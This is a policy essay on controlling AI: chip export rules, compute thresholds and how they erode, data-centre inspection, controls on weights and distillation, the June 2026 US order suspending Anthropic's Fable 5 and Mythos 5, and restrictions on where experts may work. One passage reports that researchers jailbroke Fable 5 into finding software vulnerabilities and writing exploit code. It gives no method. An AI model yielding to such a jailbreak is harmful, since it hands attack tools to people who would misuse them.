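Early signs suggest that the rule matters commercially. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It also says Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them abroad. That would push some of the most valuable work onto smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

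### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows where Chinese companies would be without them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which isn't a large gap after three years of controls. If methods become three times as efficient each year, six months of progress makes up for having about 40% fewer chips.

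As the Cairo Review points out, DeepSeek's release of two strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 shows that Chinese companies can build advanced AI despite the controls, though the controls may still have had an effect. The same essay quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying of DeepSeek that with unlimited compute "they might become a closer competitor". Clark is hardly neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for export controls, but his claim is plausible because a laboratory short of chips can't test as many ideas at scale.

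The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies may be the effort those companies make to get around them. They would have much less reason to rent computers abroad or buy smuggled chips if they could get equally good chips at home. These workarounds also show that the controls can be bypassed, and each chip the companies gain access to this way reduces the harm.

China's own chips are helping its companies, though how much is unclear. James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market, but they would do so even if they were slow and scarce, because the best foreign chips are barred. Scher and colleagues describe an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, and the Cairo Review describes Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole industry inside China. But Chinese factories still can't get ASML's EUV machines, and the US government restricts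 other tools and Americans' help in running them.

### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of chip controls say they delay the countries they target. AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so a country that loses its supplier has to keep finding replacements, and copying the supply chain is slow. Critics reply that the controls create the competitor they were meant to prevent. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers, revenue and experience it would otherwise have had to compete for. Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, makes a milder version of this argument when he says America is best served if the world builds its AI on American technology.

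The Cairo Review puts the controls' damage to chip companies in several countries at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. It also argues that the controls provoked China's restrictions on minerals and made cooperation on AI safety harder. Its most serious warning is that Chinese leaders might take action against Taiwan that they would not otherwise have considered if they came to believe that American companies were close to AGI and were using TSMC's chips to get there.

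Much of the disagreement is about whether China would have held back its own chip industry if it had been free to buy American chips. The events of 2026 are a partial test. The United States reopened sales of a powerful chip, and the Chinese government let in only a few. Renewed sales were evidently not enough to make Beijing give up on self-sufficiency. A critic could argue, perhaps rightly, that China had by then learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. That argument bears on what the United States should have done in 2022, but it gives little reason to think that more sales now would slow Huawei.

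Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to defend than controls on chips. Selling a chip adds to a rival's computing power for a few years, whereas selling chipmaking machines could add to it for much longer. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could normally sell each other chips, but selling the machines would need unanimous consent from an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. Without a treaty, a government worried about creating a rival industry could still sell some chips and withhold the machines. US policy on the H200 in early 2026 came close to this.

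The value of export controls also depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose controls hold China back for five years but leave it with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Someone who expects AGI within three years will think this a good trade, while someone who expects it in fifteen may think it a terrible one. People who argue about whether export controls "work" often disagree because they expect AGI at different times.

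### Monitoring data centres

To limit what domestic companies build, a government also has to monitor how they use their chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is one of the more detailed proposals for doing this.

Under Article V, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility.

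Article VII covers how the chips are used once they are there. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running a finished one, so a cluster with slow cables could still run finished models for users but would be of little use for training.

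Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit is 16 chips, so they would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians to find the smallest clusters. Chips that could securely report their own use would make inspection less intrusive, but they probably need another two to five years of development. Until then, somebody would have to inspect in person.

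Sastry and colleagues discuss several similar measures, including an international chip registry, but disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. They warn that compute controls could expose personal data and trade secrets and could concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, but dangerous training runs may not always stay large.

### Compute thresholds and how they erode

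A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Article IV of the draft treaty sets two main thresholds. A developer could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and anything above 10^24 would be illegal. To stop people from building on older models, the treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train those models further.

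Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it. So they propose limiting training compute, which can at least be counted in advance. Their upper limit is strict enough that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. They defend this partly as a safety margin, since better methods will make future models of the same size more capable.

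The limit of 16 chips follows from the two thresholds. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could easily do a run that needs approval, but a run that breaks the ban would take so long that few people would try it.

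This protection weakens as methods improve. If a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP to produce today, and the compute needed falls threefold each year (the rate Scher and colleagues use), then after four years it would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 81 less.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
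| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 of an H100 |

After four years, a training run that would once have taken two years on an undeclared cluster takes nine days. Officials could respond by lowering the limits, as the draft treaty allows, but the last column shows that by the third year the limit on undeclared hardware would be less than one H100. Inspectors who had been looking for 16 chips in a warehouse would then have to worry about ordinary computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

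The speed of this erosion is very uncertain. If the compute needed falls 1.57-fold a year, the lowest estimate of recent progress, it will take about ten years to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, compared with two years if it falls tenfold a year. One large discovery could also bring several years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

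A fixed threshold creates the opposite problem for regulators who care about the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that it soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier, and so catches smaller companies that may struggle to comply. A threshold meant to track the frontier should therefore rise over time, while one meant to cap capability should fall. The paper also notes that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their improvement to additional training after the initial run. A regulator who counted only the compute in the initial run would have underestimated their importance.

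A limit on chips alone would not last, so the draft treaty also bans research into more efficient methods to slow the erosion. The chip limits might themselves slow it a little. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains from better methods appear only in very large training runs, progress would probably be slower than threefold a year in a world that allowed no such runs, and the thresholds would last longer than the table suggests.

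## Controlling models, algorithms and data

Chip controls become less effective as algorithms improve, so a government may also want to control the algorithms and the models that companies build with them. Both are harder to withhold than chips because people can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the copy. Researchers who change employers can explain many algorithms to their new colleagues from memory.

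Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, so chip controls offer some protection after a leak. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and no government can be sure of getting every copy back.

### Stored weights

Weights resemble a traditional controlled good more than algorithms or data do, because they are files that a few companies keep on known computers. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mostly concerned chips, also created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, as the Government Accountability Office describes. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. That is about 33 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

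Nobody could export such weights to the most restricted group of countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. In other foreign countries, only companies with headquarters in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff. Those standards probably mattered more than the licence, because a company has little reason to send its most valuable files to a rival state, and a licence requirement does not stop theft.

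The government never enforced this control. In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued only a press release announcing a plan to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though lawyers and journalists often date the repeal to that month. The control on weights remained in the regulations until the formal repeal eighteen months later, which Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

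### Methods and training data

Export law gives governments almost no control over methods that researchers have published. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the US Export Administration Regulations, the main rules on what people may send abroad, exempt software already in wide circulation. The regulations treat published research in much the same way. To restrict a method, a government would have to stop researchers from publishing it, but free-speech law limits such bans in many countries.

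Secret methods are easier to protect. The US government can use trade secret law and the deemed-export rule. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas but not those with green cards.

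If the Commerce Department put training methods on its control list, an AI company might need a licence before an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office could read the code. The rule would cover algorithms, but the company would comply by restricting which employees could see them. The rule also couldn't remove what the engineer had already learned.

Restricting data is a weak way to control AI, even though better data explains much of the recent progress. The datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment, for example, were public, and anyone may already have a copy. A government could use privacy and copyright law to slow its own companies by restricting the data they collect, but these laws do little against a foreign rival whose government doesn't enforce them. A government could still help companies keep secret the data they produce or buy, such as answers written by experts, but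 this is much like protecting a secret algorithm.

### Distillation and open weights

Developers can also get valuable training data from other companies' models through distillation. They send a huge number of questions to a model and train a new one on its answers, without seeing the original's weights or code. The new model imitates the original imperfectly, but it can pick up abilities that cost the original developer a great deal to create. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models.

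Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the answers the company sends to its customers. The company has to watch those customers instead. It can limit the number of questions, look for accounts that send them in bulk, and turn away customers it can't identify. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and a patient distiller can spread the questions over many accounts.

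Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone copy, alter and run the models without asking. The Diffusion Rule exempted these open-weight models, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it. A government has to act before the release, and it can only do so with developers within its reach.

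Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. People who use such a service probably care more about price than most customers, so the figure may well overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, foreign users who lose access to American models can switch to open-weight ones, so a US control on a closed model can deny them only its advantage over the best open model.

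### The order of June 2026

The United States tried to control access to a closed model in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

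Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

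At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs an export licence, and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

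This letter was far broader. Anthropic would need a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter's text in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

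The order applied to a customer in Paris, a foreign student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Americans at home could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that night. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

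After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. From 26 June Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the order even though it was the version with more safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

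In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government more early access to its future models.

The order probably did very little to stop anyone from copying what Amazon had done. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the test covered only one technique. A more powerful jailbreak might have exposed abilities that no other model had.

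Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report of this, but the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

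Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared. For the provision on emerging technologies, the Act requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice first. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether it had taken these steps in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

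According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He explained that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences. That may be a good defence under section 744.22, but it doesn't show that the department could use section 4817 without following the steps it requires.

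Even if the models were controlled technology, Anthropic may not have been exporting them. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the weights stay on a server in the United States and the engineer gets back text. If the engineer is in San Francisco, the government has to use the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that even a brief look at an item is not necessarily one. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code, so calling the model's answer a release of the model is a stretch, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

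The department's record on cloud computing supports this. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although they sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

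The government's most promising reply is that a rival could use distillation to build a working imitation of a model from its answers. If enough answers make this possible, supplying them in bulk comes close to handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. With effort, an expert can work back from object code to something like the programmer's source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

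Critics could take this good analogy further. Someone who receives object code has the whole program and can keep running it, while a Fable 5 user loses access to the model once Anthropic closes the account. If giving a foreign colleague the whole program isn't a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting that colleague send questions to Fable 5 would be. But the argument works only for users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

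Anthropic also had a possible defence in the exemption for software in wide circulation. If letting people use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released it to a very large part of the public, which closely resembles publication. This defence would not have helped with Mythos 5, which few people could use.

A control on weights would have had a stronger legal basis, since the weights are the technology itself. But it would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and not people who use the model over the internet. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers might include the people needed to fix the safeguards. Using the existing entry for weights would also have been awkward for the government because, as Chris McGuire remarked on ChinaTalk, the administration was declining to enforce the earlier control on models while introducing this one.

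Another possibility was to control the models' answers. If a model tells a foreign user how to make something that export law covers, the answer may be controlled technology, and the user has received it. But Lutnick's letter named two models and didn't specify any kind of answer or what it might help someone build. Such a control would also be hard to enforce. According to Just Security, a conversation with a public model leaves little evidence that an outsider could discover. It also isn't obvious whether the exporter is the company or the person who typed the question.

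The Treasury has already used sanctions law to restrict cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law might not avoid these obstacles, because it protects "informational materials", which may include what a model writes.

No court has ruled on the June order. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control and emergency law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A government that withdraws such an order within three weeks will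 usually avoid a ruling. With no judgment against it, the Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another company.

### Was the government right to act first?

Someone could accept most of the legal criticism and still think the order was sensible. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a short commentary by Loveless, an export lawyer, makes this case. Export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as goods. If officials believe a jailbreak is giving foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to cut off access and settle the technical argument afterwards, because Anthropic could recover from losing a few weeks of business but nobody could take back an attack tool that had reached a hostile intelligence service. Mayer Brown, though doubtful about the law, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a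 factual basis for that fear.

Even the worldwide scope is partly defensible. A Chinese intelligence officer would probably open an account under a false name and address, so an order limited to China would have been easy to evade. Reddie also points out that most foreigners benefit from American AI by using models that never leave the country, which a rule covering only possession of the weights would not have restricted.

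The government's selectiveness gives critics a strong reply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, notes that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February because the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic.

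Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the government's evaluation.

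R Street also argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a cloud service has none. This seems wrong. Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, and the company cut off customers everywhere within hours of the letter. Chip controls have never worked that quickly. A hosted model is easier to withhold than a chip in that the owner keeps possession and can stop the service at any time, but it was difficult to withhold the model from some people and not others.

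The letter also gave the government influence over other companies. A White House executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. By late June OpenAI was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

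In August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The June order may have achieved more by helping the government see new models before the public does, if that was the aim, than by denying anyone Fable 5. But it also showed other governments that Washington can switch off an American model without warning, which R Street argues gives them a reason to build their own.

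### Sorting users by nationality

The June order was a control on technology, but to obey it selectively, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by citizenship or immigration status, including people using their employer's account. A chip exporter, by comparison, has to find out where a shipment is going and who owns the buyer.

AI companies don't normally collect users' nationality. According to R Street, Anthropic had an email address, an IP address and a registration form that didn't ask about nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, which anyone can disguise with a commercial VPN. Even a correct location would not have been enough, because a French engineer in San Francisco still counted as a foreign person.

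Anthropic would have found it easier to identify foreign nationals among its own staff, since American employers check their employees' right to work. But applying the controls to them would have locked some of its researchers out of its best models. Lutnick's decision to exempt them from the Mythos 5 controls in the first round suggests officials saw the problem. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very difficult for American AI companies to secure the foreign talent they depend on, whatever the government's visa policy.

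BIS avoided both the legal and the practical difficulty in its November 2026 rule on rented chips. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on how the chips will be used. Because the rule regulates the chips, nobody has to decide whether renting out computing time is an export. Checking where a data centre's large corporate customers have their headquarters is also much easier than checking the passports of millions of individuals. The rule covers remote access to chips and servers, according to BIS (2026), so it did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

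While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that the change was made to comply with the order. If AI companies start to verify customers' citizenship routinely, a government could cut off only foreigners, or only the citizens of a few countries, and the companies would lose much less by obeying. That would make such an order easier to issue and to keep in force for years. An American customer could still pass the answers on to a foreign colleague. R Street Institute points out that the June order didn't prevent this either.

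## Stopping a country's own experts from working for a rival

Keeping chips and models at home doesn't stop researchers from taking their knowledge to jobs abroad, so some governments restrict their own experts. China stops some of its experts from leaving the country. The United States lets its citizens go where they like but bars them from certain work for Chinese chipmakers. Taiwan and South Korea combine travel rules, employment contracts and long prison sentences.

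### China's exit-ban regulation

News reports often treat two separate Chinese measures as one. The first is a published regulation that lets officials impose exit bans on people who have broken technology export rules. The second is an unpublished requirement that selected AI experts get approval before they travel abroad, whether or not they have broken any rule.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulation on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives an English translation. Under Article 4, officials can keep a citizen in China for six months to three years for crossing the border illegally, obtaining travel documents by fraud, or endangering national security while abroad. The same article lets the commerce ministry and other central departments ban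 a citizen from leaving for breaking rules on export control or the technology trade, if this "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". It sets no maximum term for these bans.

Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that this provision requires a violation and officials may not hold somebody merely because of their occupation or employer. But a researcher could commit one quite easily. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care when an employee plans to join a foreign competitor.

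The wording also gives officials wide discretion. They can ban someone for a border offence only after that person has served a detention penalty, but the technology provision does not mention any earlier penalty or finding. The danger to security only has to be possible. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so might affect national security. Officials could probably use that exception often in AI cases, and a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport.

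China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses these powers only "after there are cases of implementation" (The New Indian Express).

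A Chinese law in force since 2013 already lets central departments stop a citizen from leaving if they think the person may endanger national security or interests. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, concludes that the new regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis. A Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, said the regulation would "legalize" border practices that previously had no basis in law, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Taiwan has a particular reason to worry because Beijing regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens, so officials could in principle apply Article 4 to a Taiwanese chip engineer visiting Shanghai.

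### Approval before travel

The approval requirement is known mainly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that the requirement applied to some startup founders, researchers and executives, whom officials chose for their importance to the country and not just their seniority or employer. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for approval. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States but had not forbidden them to go.

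In September Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children now needed permission too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that this applied to the families of some executives in AI and semiconductors, and that officials planned to add more people. It is unclear whether the families of all restricted experts are included.

Reuters could not immediately verify the May report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), and the Chinese industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The reports are still plausible because China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, officials and managers of state companies, although applying such controls to private AI companies is new.

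The September regulation doesn't clearly authorise these travel restrictions. Song and Guan write that it creates no new system of exit approval, and a spouse who has never seen the company's code doesn't break an export rule by travelling. Officials may be relying on the broader 2013 law or on informal pressure, since a founder whose company depends on government goodwill will probably ask permission to travel if told to. Officials probably restrict families so that experts who do travel have a reason to come back.

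China has also restricted how companies move their staff. Outbound-investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 cover sending technical personnel across borders and organising people to work in other countries, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A company can move an entire team abroad, which may harm China more than losing one top researcher.

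### What happened to Manus

The dispute over Manus began with such a move. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 the company became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta acquired it on 29 December.

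In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that they could still travel within the country.

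In April the Chinese government told Meta to undo the purchase. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By early September its original founders were running it, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji are now allowed to leave China.

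The Chinese government succeeded in undoing a completed sale between a Singaporean company and an American one. The exit ban probably helped, although Meta had its own reasons to comply, including the billions of dollars a year it earns from Chinese advertisers. The ban did less to protect knowledge. Meta owned Manus for about five months before separating the data systems, which gave its engineers time to learn how Manus worked, and the government could not take back whatever they learned.

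The ban was also possible only because two people who lived in Singapore came to Beijing when officials asked them to. Other Chinese founders abroad may now decline such an invitation or stop visiting China, so the method will probably work less well if China uses it again.

### The American rule on chip plants

The United States restricts its people's activities rather than their movement. On 7 October 2022, as part of its first large round of chip controls against China, the Commerce Department published a rule on the activities of "US persons", a term that includes American citizens, green-card holders and protected refugees anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anybody physically in the United States.

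A US person needs a licence to support the development or production of chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. The rule defines advanced chips as any of the following: logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors; DRAM memory chips at 18 nanometres or better; and NAND flash memory chips with at least 128 layers. Support includes shipping equipment to the plant, servicing that equipment, and helping others do either.

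The rule matters most for equipment that other US export controls do not cover. If a Chinese plant buys a machine made in Japan without American technology, the United States may have no power over the machine, but it can forbid an American engineer to repair it. The Commerce Department based the rule on an older one that stops Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes, arguing that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

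Companies reacted within days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of flash memory. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many of them were born in China and had become US citizens while working in Silicon Valley, and they now had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship. Not all of them kept their citizenship. The toolmaker AMEC used to list its founder, Gerald Yin, as American in its annual reports, but its report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

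There is no public count of how many people left because of the rule, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the controls on machines announced the same day. Losing American help did not stop advanced production, since SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was producing a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei phones by August 2023. The loss may have made production slower or more expensive, because a plant that can't get an experienced engineer to fix a machine will waste more silicon, but outsiders rarely see how much is wasted.

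In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted from the rule Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, as long as no Chinese company controls their employer. The rule now applies mainly to Americans who work for Chinese companies. This seems sensible, since governments can control ASML's sales by regulating the company directly.

The October 2022 rule does not stop an American from joining a Chinese AI laboratory and training language models there. Extending it to such work would be difficult because "supporting AI development" could describe much of the software industry, whereas a chip plant has a known location and manufacturing process. Officials could instead list particular laboratories where Americans may not work, as they already list companies that may not receive American goods. Americans could still renounce their citizenship to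 do the work, as Yin appears to have done.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have faced this problem for longer than the AI industry has, because Chinese companies have spent years recruiting their chip engineers.

One of two laws that Taiwan amended in 2022 requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding to get permission before travelling to mainland China. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work, and violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The rule doesn't cover every engineer at TSMC, because the company pays for most of its own research.

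The other amendment created a crime of economic espionage. Anyone who steals trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign power can go to prison for five to twelve years. Anyone who steals them for use outside Taiwan, but not for a foreign power, faces three to ten years. The first official list of technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

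In the first prominent prosecution, in August 2025, prosecutors charged three people with stealing TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets, allegedly to help the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron win business as a supplier. The case had nothing to do with China. That November TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, over confidentiality and non-compete obligations. Intel denied that anything improper had happened. A company's rivals are whoever makes competing products, and they may be based in countries its government considers friendly.

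South Korea relies more on contracts. Under a law that took effect in August 2022, a company with a "national strategic technology" can designate key specialists and sign agreements with them. These agreements can restrict moves to foreign competitors and require the specialists to say where they work afterwards. If a specialist has consented, a company that fears a leak can ask the government for that person's entry and exit records. South Korea can therefore find out about a suspicious trip, but it can't forbid it. Leaking a strategic technology abroad carries a prison sentence of at least five years.

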